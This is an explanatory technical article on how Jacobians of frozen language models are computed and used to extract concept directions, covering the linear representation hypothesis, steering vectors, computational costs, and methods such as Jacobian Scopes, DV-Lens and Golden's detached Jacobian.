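# Extracting concept directions from frozen language models with Jacobians

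## Jacobians and concept directions in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. It represents the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them step by step to produce this prediction. Interpretability research tries to work out what these vectors represent. Some of this research uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers compute Jacobians between vectors at different places inside a trained model and use them to extract directions that stand for concepts such as a country, a language or a sport.

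Hernandez et al. (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used Jacobians to approximate how a model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to a related object, such as the trumpet. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrote a model's whole computation on one prompt as a set of matrices. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from researchers at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives each entry in a model's vocabulary its own direction. These methods all leave the model unchanged and rely on the same few concepts from model architecture and linear algebra.

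### From text to hidden states

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector called its input embedding, which is the same whatever text surrounds the token. The model's width is the number of entries in this vector, which is 3,072 in the small open model Llama 3.2 3B.

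The model keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers (28 in Llama 3.2 3B). Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the stream. The value of the residual stream at one layer and position is a hidden state. At the first layer, a hidden state encodes little more than the token at that position; in later layers, it also contains information computed from the context. A change at one position can affect that position and later ones, but not earlier ones.

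Two operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. A final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary token, then multiplies the result and produces a score, or logit, for every token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. (Applying these closing steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer is a popular shortcut, the logit lens.)

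The model's weights are the numbers in its lookup table, layers and unembedding matrix. Training adjusts them using the derivatives of an error measure with respect to the weights. The methods discussed here are applied after training. They hold the weights fixed, so the model is called frozen, and differentiate with respect to the vectors that pass through it. The Jacobian of a frozen model still changes with the text because the model is a nonlinear function.

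The term "token embedding" can be confusing because writers use it both for the input embedding and for the hidden state at a token's position. Golden differentiates with respect to the input embeddings. Hernandez and colleagues differentiate with respect to the hidden state at the subject's last token, partway through the model. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of map but calls this hidden state the "subject token embedding". When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the subject's input embedding instead, the resulting map matched the model's answers far less often, because the early layers had not yet added what the model knows about the subject.

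### The Jacobian and the first-order approximation

If a function f maps a vector of n numbers to a vector of m numbers, its Jacobian J at a point x₀ is a matrix with m rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes and the other inputs are held fixed. Each row therefore contains the effects of all the inputs on one output, and each column contains the effects of one input on all the outputs. Between two hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, the Jacobian is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries.

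The Jacobian supplies the best straight-line approximation to the function near x₀. Mathematicians call it the first-order Taylor expansion:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x − x₀)

For example, let f take two numbers (a, b) and return (a × b, a² + b). At the point (2, 1), the output is (2, 5) and the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (4, 1). Near this point, the first output grows at a rate of 1 per unit of a and 2 per unit of b, and the second grows at a rate of 4 per unit of a and 1 per unit of b.

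| Step away from (2, 1) | Predicted output | True output | Error in each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (2.3, 5.5) | (2.31, 5.51) | 0.01 |
| (2, 2) | (8, 15) | (12, 19) | 4 |

The second step is 20 times as long as the first, and its error is 400 times as large, because the approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the step. This matters for language models because replacing one concept with another can be a large step in the space of hidden states. Only experiments on real models can determine how accurate first-order predictions remain for such steps.

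The expansion is affine rather than linear, because it adds a fixed offset after multiplying the input by a matrix. Rearranging the formula above gives f(x) ≈ Jx + b, with b = f(x₀) − Jx₀. In the example, J times (2, 1) is (4, 9), but the function's true value is (2, 5), so the offset b is (−2, −4). Because of this offset, multiplying an input by an ordinary Jacobian does not generally reproduce the output. Golden's method removes the offset by changing how the derivative treats the model's nonlinear parts, while Hernandez and colleagues keep the offset and estimate it.

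Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the result of normalizing it, so the derivative of the normalization along the vector's own direction is zero. Hernandez and colleagues point out that a Jacobian taken through normalization steps may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. In their measurements the Jacobian underestimated the size, so they multiplied the matrix by a constant greater than 1.

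### Singular values, pseudoinverses and stable rank

A matrix with millions of entries is hard to interpret directly. Singular value decomposition breaks it into simpler parts. For any matrix it finds a set of input directions at right angles to each other, a matching set of output directions, also at right angles, and a gain for each pair. The directions are the singular vectors v₁, v₂, … and u₁, u₂, …, and the gains are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, so that

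J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix in the example has singular values of about 4.41 and 1.59. A tiny step in the direction (0.92, 0.38) moves the output 4.41 times as far, in the direction (0.38, 0.92), while a step at right angles to it moves the output only 1.59 times as far. For a Jacobian inside a language model, the later computation is most sensitive to changes along the leading input directions, and those changes move the output along the leading output directions.

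Researchers often want to run such a matrix backwards: given a change they would like to see in the output, which change in the input produces it? Inverting the matrix means dividing by the gains, and this is where trouble starts. Suppose that the gains are 10 and 0.01. A change of one unit along each output direction then requires an input step of 0.1 along the first input direction and of 100 along the second. The weak direction swamps the strong one. A low-rank pseudoinverse avoids this by keeping only the k largest singular values, inverting those and dropping the rest:

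J⁺ = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + … + (1/σₖ)vₖuₖᵀ

Hernandez and colleagues use it for this reason when they compute how to edit a subject's hidden state so that the model names a different object.

The ordinary pseudoinverse, which keeps all the non-zero singular values, can also recover how much of each direction a vector contains when the directions overlap. For example, the vector (5, 3) is twice the direction (1, 0) plus three times the direction (1, 1). Its inner products with the two directions are 5 and 8, because each includes part of the other direction's contribution. Multiplying the vector by the pseudoinverse of the matrix whose columns are the two directions gives the actual amounts, 2 and 3. The Anthropic researchers use this to exchange one concept for another inside a hidden state.

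The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and it is a poor guide to how many directions matter. A minute change in the entries can turn a zero into a tiny positive number and raise the rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, explain. The stable rank is a steadier measure. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared:

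stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 5, but its stable rank is 104/100, or 1.04, because the largest singular value contributes 100 of the 104 in the sum of squared singular values. The stable rank of a non-zero matrix is at least 1 and at most the rank, and it equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large the rank is.

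Ipsen and Saibaba also show that the stable rank has some odd properties. If a diagonal matrix has the five singular values above as its entries, deleting the column that contains the 10 raises the stable rank from 1.04 to 4, even though the matrix gets smaller. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one doesn't change its rank, but it can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. Golden uses the stable rank to track how many directions matter from layer to layer, and such numbers depend on how the coordinates are scaled.

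### Concept directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A concept direction is a vector in the space of hidden states whose presence or size researchers take to represent a concept. This interpretation depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. The weak form is enough to justify looking for concept directions.

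It also comes in different senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out:

- In the subspace sense, differences between matched pairs line up. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", and that shared direction represents the concept male/female.
- In the measurement sense, a linear function of the model's representation gives the probability of the concept, for example the probability that the output will be in French.
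- In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the representation changes one concept and leaves the others alone, for example by turning English output into French.

Park and colleagues proved that these senses are connected. Differences between output words yield a measurement direction, and differences between contexts yield an intervention direction. Multiplying the measurement direction by the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix, which describes how those vectors spread out across the vocabulary, gives the intervention direction. The researchers tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and for 26 of them the word pairs lined up far better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Adding the male-to-female direction to the context "Long live the" moved "king" from first place among the predicted next words to fifth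 and then out of the top five, while "queen" moved into first place.

The theory covers the unembedding and the representation from which the model predicts the next word, and Park and colleagues say that they do not treat the intermediate layers. Most of the Jacobian methods work on those layers, so for them the linear representation hypothesis remains an assumption that each experiment has to support. Some concepts also do not fit on a single line. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) cite the days of the week and the months, which models represent in a circle, so capturing them takes two dimensions.

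Researchers use concept directions for measurement, or reading, and for intervention, called writing or steering. Reading means taking the inner product of a hidden state h with a vector w, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. A vector fitted for this purpose is a linear probe. Writing means replacing h by h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. Many researchers use the same vector for w and v.

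Yao and colleagues argue that displacements and readouts are different kinds of object. Suppose we change a model's units so that the first coordinate of every hidden state doubles and the rest of the model compensates. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a readout of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical before the change and now point in different directions. Identifying one with the other therefore requires a choice of how to measure lengths and angles, which the linear representation hypothesis does not supply.

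Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions in three models, comparing how well each one read a concept from the hidden states and how well it wrote the concept into the model's output. They kept the disturbance to unrelated text equal, so that no direction had a larger effect just because it was applied more strongly. The best readers separated examples with the concept from examples without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time. For truthfulness, though, the direction that read best changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. This is because a probe can gain accuracy from anything that varies with the concept, whether or not the model's output depends on it. For sentiment, the best reader wrote about as well as the difference of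 averages, so the gap depends on the concept.

### Differences of means, and what a derivative adds

That difference of averages is the usual way of finding a concept direction. Researchers collect a set P of texts that show the concept and a set N of texts that do not, run the model on all of them, record the hidden states at one layer and subtract:

v = (average of h over P) − (average of h over N)

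Versions of this method differ in how many examples they use. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses a single contrasting pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. The Anthropic researchers compare their lens with a closely related method, in which they record the hidden state after the request "Tell me about" a concept and subtract the average hidden state for 100 other concepts.

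The two sets of texts should differ only in the concept, but *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that they often also differ in length, syntax, shared words or answer format, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Under all five reassignments, steering favoured the original letters more than the original meanings. In one, the effect was 3.00 on their scale for the original letters and −0.33 for the intended meanings. On a different data set of moral judgements, steering favoured the meanings, so the problem is not universal, but the method used to build the directions would not have revealed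 it.

Derivatives can also give a concept direction, starting from the model's output. The derivative of an output, such as the score of the token "France", with respect to a hidden state is a vector that gives the direction in which a small change to that state raises the score fastest. This requires no texts about France. The Anthropic researchers average such derivatives over a thousand ordinary, unlabelled prompts and obtain directions for the entire vocabulary at once. The relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues do need examples, but only eight subject–object pairs for each relation. Gao and colleagues used derivatives to diagnose their faulty directions. They differentiated the gap between the scores of two answer letters and found a small set of directions that control the choice of letter. The part of the steering vector that lay in this set made up 15.4 per cent of its squared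 length but accounted for 96.3 per cent of its effect on the choice of letter.

The Jacobian measures how the output changes when the hidden state changes and the weights and the rest of the input stay fixed. This is a causal effect, though only to first order and only for the prompts used, whereas a difference of means measures what tends to accompany a concept in the chosen texts. However, the Jacobian approach needs an output that stands for the concept. According to the comparison of methods in *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Jacobian lens, the things it can miss include concepts that do not fit into one token and content that the model never puts into words.

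The derivative of a score with respect to the hidden state is a readout, because its inner product with a small change in the hidden state gives the predicted change in the score. It is also the most efficient direction for writing to the hidden state only if the size of a change is measured by its Euclidean length. The derivative guarantees an accurate prediction only for small changes, so the effect of adding the vector at full strength has to be checked by intervening on the model.

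## Computing the derivatives and what they cost

Deep-learning software such as PyTorch computes derivatives by automatic differentiation. It records every operation while the model runs, then works through the record in reverse and applies the chain rule at each step. To get a Jacobian between hidden states, a researcher uses this software in four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the frozen model (the forward pass) and keep the intermediate values.
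2. Choose a source, which is the hidden state at some layer and token position.
3. Choose a target, such as the last hidden state at the final position, and a direction v in the target's space.
4. Start from v and differentiate backwards from the target to the source (the backward pass).

### What one backward pass gives

The Jacobian from source to target is a product of many Jacobians, one for each step of the computation in between. Multiplying these matrices together would be slow. The backward pass avoids this by starting with the row vector vᵀ at the target and multiplying it by one step's Jacobian at a time, so it only has to hold vectors. The result, vᵀJ, is a vector-Jacobian product. In the earlier example, the Jacobian had rows (1, 2) and (4, 1). Choosing v = (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the first row, and choosing v = (1, 1) gives (5, 3), the sum of both rows.

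A vector v with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere therefore picks out row i. The same pass gives that row for every source position in the prompt and every layer between the target and the earliest source layer, because the derivative is computed through all of them. A full matrix needs one pass per output coordinate, or 3,072 passes for Llama 3.2 3B.

Keeping a separate Jacobian for each token adds storage. Each matrix has 9.4 million entries and takes up about 38 MB at 32-bit precision (four bytes per entry). For a 100-token prompt, the Jacobians from one layer to the final position take up 3.8 GB, and those from all 28 layers take up about 106 GB. Methods that average over tokens can keep a running total instead and store only one matrix per layer, or about 1 GB in all.

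### The price of a full matrix

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a single backward pass at 0.027 seconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. They switched off the derivatives with respect to the weights, which a frozen model does not need. At that speed, 3,072 backward passes would take about 83 seconds for one prompt.

In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer measured the compute needed for a full set of matrices on GPT-2-medium, which has a width of 1,024 and 355 million weights, using prompts of 128 tokens. The engineer ran eight copies of a prompt at a time, each with a different output coordinate, so one run did the work of eight backward passes. A hundred prompts took 40 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, so the thousand prompts that the Anthropic researchers used would take nearly seven hours. The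 engineer estimated that a thousand prompts would take 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is close to the total given by a simple rule of two operations per weight, per token, per backward pass.

By the same rule, the arithmetic grows faster than the model's width, because a wider model needs more passes and each pass runs through more weights. A model with 8 billion weights and a width of 4,096 would need about 90 times as much arithmetic as GPT-2-medium.

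The computing time depends on the earliest source layer, since the same run also gives the derivatives for later layers in no extra time. On GPT-2-medium, a run of eight passes took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 for each layer it crossed. Starting from layer 12 of 24 therefore takes about 113 milliseconds, and starting from layer 4 takes about 185.

Random probes can cut the number of passes. If each entry of a vector r is +1 or −1 at random, the matrix rrᵀ has ones on its diagonal and its other entries average out to zero over many draws, so on average it is the identity matrix. One backward pass gives the row rᵀJ, and multiplying r by that row gives a matrix that equals J on average. For *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made Jacobian lenses, developers used 32 probes per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, where the exact method needs 4,096 passes. Using fewer passes makes the result less accurate. With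 K independent probes of a matrix of width d, the typical error is √(d/K) times the size of the matrix (the square root of its summed squared entries). Thirty-two probes on each of 1,000 prompts give K = 32,000, which would leave an error of about 36 per cent even if every prompt had the same Jacobian.

### Summing the targets

The Jacobian lens requires the average effect of a hidden state on the current position and all later ones. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 such source-target position pairs. Computing the derivatives for each target position separately would take 128 passes per output coordinate, or 393,216 in total for a model of width 3,072.

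A simple property of derivatives removes the factor of 128: the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Let z be the target hidden states and h the source hidden states, and add up coordinate i of z over all positions s before differentiating:

∂(Σₛ zₛ[i]) / ∂hₜ = Σₛ ∂zₛ[i] / ∂hₜ

A token cannot affect earlier positions, so only targets from t onwards contribute. One backward pass computes the left-hand side for every source position t at once. The pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this by placing a 1 at coordinate i of every target position and running the pass as usual. The full computation again takes one pass per output coordinate. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the lens on small open models, also sums over source positions. Its developer adds the same vector of zeros to the hidden state at every position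 and differentiates with respect to that vector.

The sums cannot be separated afterwards, so a researcher who wants one particular pair of positions has to run a separate pass. Separating each hidden state's effect on its own position from its effect on later positions still takes little compute. Blocking the derivative wherever attention carries information between positions leaves only the effect on the same position, and subtracting this from the total gives the effect on later positions.

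The shortcut is exact apart from rounding. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compares it with a brute-force Jacobian and reports a discrepancy of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. It also confirms that the matrix is the identity when the source and target layers are the same, as it should be. In *JLence*, the same check gives the identity multiplied by 2/(T + 1), where T is the number of tokens. Both results are correct because the first implementation sums over targets and averages over sources, while *JLence* averages over all source-target pairs. At 128 tokens, their matrices differ by a factor of 64.5. This doesn't change how a lens ranks tokens, but it matters to anyone who adds the resulting vectors to hidden states at a fixed strength or mixes prompts of different lengths.

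### When a single product is enough

Many questions require only a few directions, which can be computed without the full Jacobian J. For example, the direction for the token "France" is wᵀJ, where w is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Each token's direction takes one backward pass, so computing all of J takes fewer passes only when the number of tokens exceeds the model's width.

The Jacobian-vector product Ju gives, to first order, the change in all the outputs when a hidden state changes by u. It combines the columns of J instead of its rows. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) used such products in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* to find out what a model associates with a given country or person. They computed each product with two backward passes. The first computes wᵀJ while leaving w as a variable. The second differentiates the inner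 product of wᵀJ and u with respect to w, which gives Ju. The number of passes is the same however wide the model is.

The full Jacobian is needed to answer questions about the whole matrix, such as what all its singular values are. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) compute full Jacobians for a similar reason in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They treat the layers as steps in time and study the eigenvalues of each step, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn.

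### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues built a family of methods on the single vector-Jacobian product. They wanted to know which tokens in a prompt influence a prediction most. They take y, the final hidden state after normalization at the last position, and differentiate it with respect to each input embedding xₜ to get a Jacobian Jₜ. They then choose a direction v and reduce each token's Jacobian to one number:

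influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

The score for token t is the length of the vector-Jacobian product. To first order, this is the largest change in vᵀy per unit change in xₜ. One backward pass from vᵀy gives the scores for every token in the prompt. The method allows three choices of v.

| Method | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The unembedding row of a chosen token | The score of that token |
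| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change to y alters the predicted probabilities most | The whole distribution over next tokens |
| Temperature Scope | y scaled to length 1 | How confident the prediction is |

For Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues compute the matrix F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W and take its leading eigenvector. Here W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Temperature Scope relies on the fact that lengthening y multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which makes the distribution more peaked. In one case study, Semantic Scope traced LLaMA-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

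The researchers tested the scores by replacing the 5, 10 and 20 per cent most influential input embeddings with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with between 1 and 4 billion weights on 1,000 passages from each of two data sets, one of stories with a missing last word and one of German–English translation. Their summary score is more negative when the zeroed embeddings mattered more. On the story task with LLaMA-3.2 1B, zeroing random embeddings scored −0.26, the best existing gradient method −1.28 and Fisher Scope −1.32.

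The best of the three scopes beat the best existing method in ten of the 12 combinations of model and data set. One result was inconclusive, and the scopes lost on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The margins are often as small as the one above, and the comparison slightly favours the scopes because it picks the best of three scopes and the best of two rival gradient methods on the same passages. Fisher and Temperature Scope usually matched or beat the methods that use the correct token, although neither uses it. Adding more directions to Fisher Scope, up to 256, multiplied the number of passes but improved the score only marginally, so one well-chosen product with the Jacobian gives nearly all the information useful for this purpose.

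The influence score is a length, so it discards the direction of vᵀJₜ. A researcher looking for a concept direction keeps the vector itself.

### Reusing derivatives across concepts in DV-Lens

*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same derivatives to a model's weights. Each column of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block is a direction that the block can write into its output. For each matrix, Cui and colleagues compute the Jacobian from the block's output to the final normalized hidden state and average it over a fixed set of prompts. They then multiply all the matrix's columns by the same averaged Jacobian and the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each column promotes or suppresses.

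The averaged Jacobian can also be used for any number of concepts. For each concept, the researchers average the unembedding rows of its tokens and subtract the mean of the same quantity for the other concepts. The result, s, is the direction in the output space that distinguishes the concept from the rest. Multiplying s by the transposed Jacobian J̄ᵀ gives the concept's direction at the block. This product is the transpose of sᵀJ̄, so it is an averaged vector-Jacobian product. The directions s for C concepts add up to zero, so the last one can be calculated from the others. For the ten factual concepts in the experiments, nine backward passes per prompt would be enough to find all the directions in every block, while a full Jacobian takes thousands.

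Cui and colleagues checked the derivatives by nudging activations slightly and recording the actual change in every token's score. Over 720 cases from nine models, the predicted and observed changes had the same sign 98.0 per cent of the time. However, of the 64 tokens predicted to change most (32 rising and 32 falling), only 40.7 per cent were among those that actually did. This overlap rose from 21.4 per cent at the earliest layers they sampled to 67.2 per cent at the latest. A direction from an early layer is therefore fairly good for predicting whether a token's score will rise or fall, but poor for predicting which tokens will move most.

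They then edited weight columns along the concept directions. Across 21 models, at the best setting for each operation, removing a concept succeeded in 61 of 66 cases, adding a concept in 28, and swapping one concept for another in 23.

### Choices that change the result

Jacobians of the same model on the same prompt can differ, partly because methods treat the final normalization differently. The Jacobian lens takes derivatives before this step and normalizes only when reading out tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues differentiate through it. If z is the hidden state before normalization and ẑ is z scaled to length 1, differentiating through the normalization multiplies the Jacobian, up to a constant, by (I − ẑẑᵀ)/‖z‖. This removes changes along z and divides the rest by z's length, so prompts with long final hidden states count for less in an average. Temperature Scope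 works only if the length of the normalized state y varies. Normalization alone would give every y the same length, but these models then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which makes the lengths differ.

The Anthropic researchers usually use the second-to-last layer as the target, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They suggest that the last layer is specialized for making small adjustments to the next-token probabilities and holds less meaning.

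Differentiating the scores instead of the final hidden state adds no information, because the unembedding matrix is fixed and can be applied afterwards. It also raises the number of passes needed for a full matrix from the model's width to the size of its vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a direction that raises the score of "France" may raise every other score just as much. Differentiating the gap between two scores, or between one concept's score and the average of the others, cancels this shared part. Differentiating probabilities instead makes every direction look unimportant when the model is confident, because the derivative of a token's probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when the model is 99.9 per cent sure.

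A small change to a hidden state can alter both the content that attention moves between positions and the attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws on each of the others. An ordinary backward pass includes both effects. Researchers can instead freeze the pattern by setting the derivatives through it to zero, which keeps only the change in content. When the Anthropic researchers tried both methods, the lens recovered concepts about equally well, and freezing sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect on the output. Golden freezes the attention pattern, the nonlinear parts of the feed-forward blocks, and the normalization constant, which produces the detached Jacobian.

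Many researchers check their derivatives with finite differences. They add a small step εu to the hidden state in one run, subtract it in another, and divide the difference between the outputs by 2ε. In exact arithmetic a smaller step gives a better estimate, but a 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, and subtracting two large, nearly equal outputs loses most of them. *JLence* reports that the error on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 grew from 0.5 per cent at a step of 0.1 to 7 per cent at 0.01 and 33 per cent at 0.001, while a step of 0.01 worked well on smaller models. Backward passes don't subtract outputs like this, so a mismatch between the two methods may come from the check rather than the Jacobian.

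## An exact linear map for a single prompt

For a single prompt, Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces a model's output without the offset that an ordinary Jacobian needs. It consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input embedding and summing the results gives the output embedding, the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into scores for the next token.

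The final version of the paper, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It drops "locally" from the title and describes the maps as "pointwise" linear because each is exact only at a single input.

### The precedent in image denoising

The idea comes from neural networks that remove noise from photographs. Many of them use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given noisy image y, every ReLU unit is either on or off, so the network amounts to a chain of matrix multiplications and added constants:

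f(y) = Ay + b

Here A is the ordinary Jacobian at y, and both A and b depend on which units are on. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed all the added constants, so b is zero and the Jacobian times the image gives the output exactly.

A network without added constants is homogeneous of order 1, meaning that f(αy) = αf(y) for any positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives J(y)y = f(y). A language model is not homogeneous of order 1, but Golden's method changes the derivatives so that J(y)y = f(y) holds at one input.

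Mohan and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of A for ten photographs with added noise. Most singular values were close to zero, and the leading singular vectors looked like features of the photograph. The matching input and output vectors were nearly the same, so the network was roughly projecting each noisy image onto a low-dimensional subspace that depended on the image.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain why this matrix is meaningful in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the variance of the noise. Its leading directions are therefore the ones along which the plausible clean images differ most. A denoiser's Jacobian also correctly predicts the effect of small changes to the image,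 as long as no unit switches on or off. But small changes do switch units, so Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local".

### Which factors Golden holds constant

Golden starts from the fact that each nonlinear operation in many open-weight language models has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. If A keeps the value it had for the prompt x*, the operation becomes multiplication by a constant matrix. PyTorch's `detach` command makes the backward pass treat A(x) as a constant, which changes the derivatives but not the model's output.

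**Normalization.** This step divides a vector by a measure of its size, written here as the square root of its variance:

norm(x) = x / √var(x)

Golden holds the normalization's denominator constant when computing the Jacobian. Suppose the normalization divides a vector by its length, and the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. The output is (0.6, 0.8). With the 5 held constant, the detached Jacobian is the identity matrix divided by 5, and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives the same output. The ordinary Jacobian times (3, 4) gives (0, 0), because making the vector longer does not change the output.

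**Gated activation.** Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 use smooth activation functions in their feed-forward blocks, where the denoisers used ReLU. One of them is Swish:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so it acts as a gate on x. Golden holds the sigmoid constant and keeps x as the variable. Gemma's function, an approximation to GELU, has the same form with a different gate. Llama's function, SwiGLU, applies Swish to one projection of the input and multiplies the result by another projection. The Swish output is the gate, and Golden holds it constant.

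**Attention.** Each position computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. If Q, K and V are the matrices that contain them and d is the length of a key, the block computes

Attn = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Golden holds constant the attention pattern that the softmax produces. The values V are a matrix times the input x, so the attention output is then a fixed weighted sum of linear functions of x.

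The method also needs linear layers without added constants, as in the denoisers. Many open-weight language models already have such layers.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) had already used part of this procedure in *XAI for Transformers* to score how much each input contributes to a prediction. A simple score is the input multiplied by its derivative, and they wanted the scores to add up to the model's output. With ordinary derivatives, nearly all of the total disappears at each normalization, for the same reason that the vector (3, 4) gave (0, 0) above. Treating the attention pattern and the normalization factor as constants largely fixed this. Golden extends this treatment to the gated activations and keeps a whole matrix for each token instead of a score.

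### A worked example with Swish

Swish with β = 1 multiplies its input x by a gate, sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the gate is 0.881, so the output is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. The detached derivative treats the gate as a constant, so it equals the gate, 0.881. The ordinary derivative also includes the effect of x on the gate, and equals 1.091.

| Input | True output | Detached derivative × input | Ordinary derivative × input | First-order approximation around 2 |
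|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 2.182 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 2.291 | 1.871 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 3.272 | 2.852 |

At the input 2, multiplying the detached derivative by the input reproduces Swish's output, but doing the same with the ordinary derivative does not. At nearby inputs, the first-order approximation, which uses the ordinary derivative and an offset, is more accurate. At 3, its error is 0.005, compared with 0.215 for the detached prediction. The detached derivative is the derivative of a different function, 0.881x, which equals Swish at 2 but has a different slope there.

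### From one block to the whole model

Once the factors are constant, every block computes its output at position t as a sum of fixed matrices times the hidden states at t and earlier positions. Adding this update to the residual stream is also a linear operation. If B contains the matrices for the first layer and C those for the second, including what passes straight through the residual stream, the hidden state at position t after two layers is

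hₜ = Σₛ Cₜₛ (Σᵢ Bₛᵢ xᵢ) = Σᵢ (Σₛ CₜₛBₛᵢ) xᵢ

The bracket on the right is a single matrix for input token i. It adds up every route from token i to position t, and each route contributes the product of the matrices along it. Further layers extend the routes without changing the form of the result. Including the final normalization, with its denominator constant, gives Golden's equation for the output embedding y* of a prompt with tokens 0 to k:

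y* = J₀⁺x₀* + J₁⁺x₁* + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ*

Each J⁺ is the detached Jacobian for one token. Golden computes these matrices by running ordinary backward passes on the model with the detach commands in place, without multiplying out the routes. Stopping at an earlier layer, or at the output of a single attention or feed-forward block, gives an equally exact map for that part of the model.

The same algebra shows why the ordinary Jacobian fails so badly. A block normalizes its input first, so doubling all the hidden states that enter it does not change what it adds to the residual stream. For a single block, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input therefore recovers what the residual stream carries past the block, but none of what the block adds.

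### How well the matrices reproduce the output

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion weights, and on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a DeepSeek R1 model distilled into Qwen 3 8B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden plotted each coordinate of the true output embedding against its reconstruction. The points lay on the diagonal with the detached Jacobian but far from it with the ordinary Jacobian.

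In 64-bit arithmetic, the length of the error was around 10⁻¹⁴ of the length of the output. That is about 45 times the relative precision of 64-bit numbers (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but rounding errors build up over the many operations in a model, so rounding alone could account for the error.

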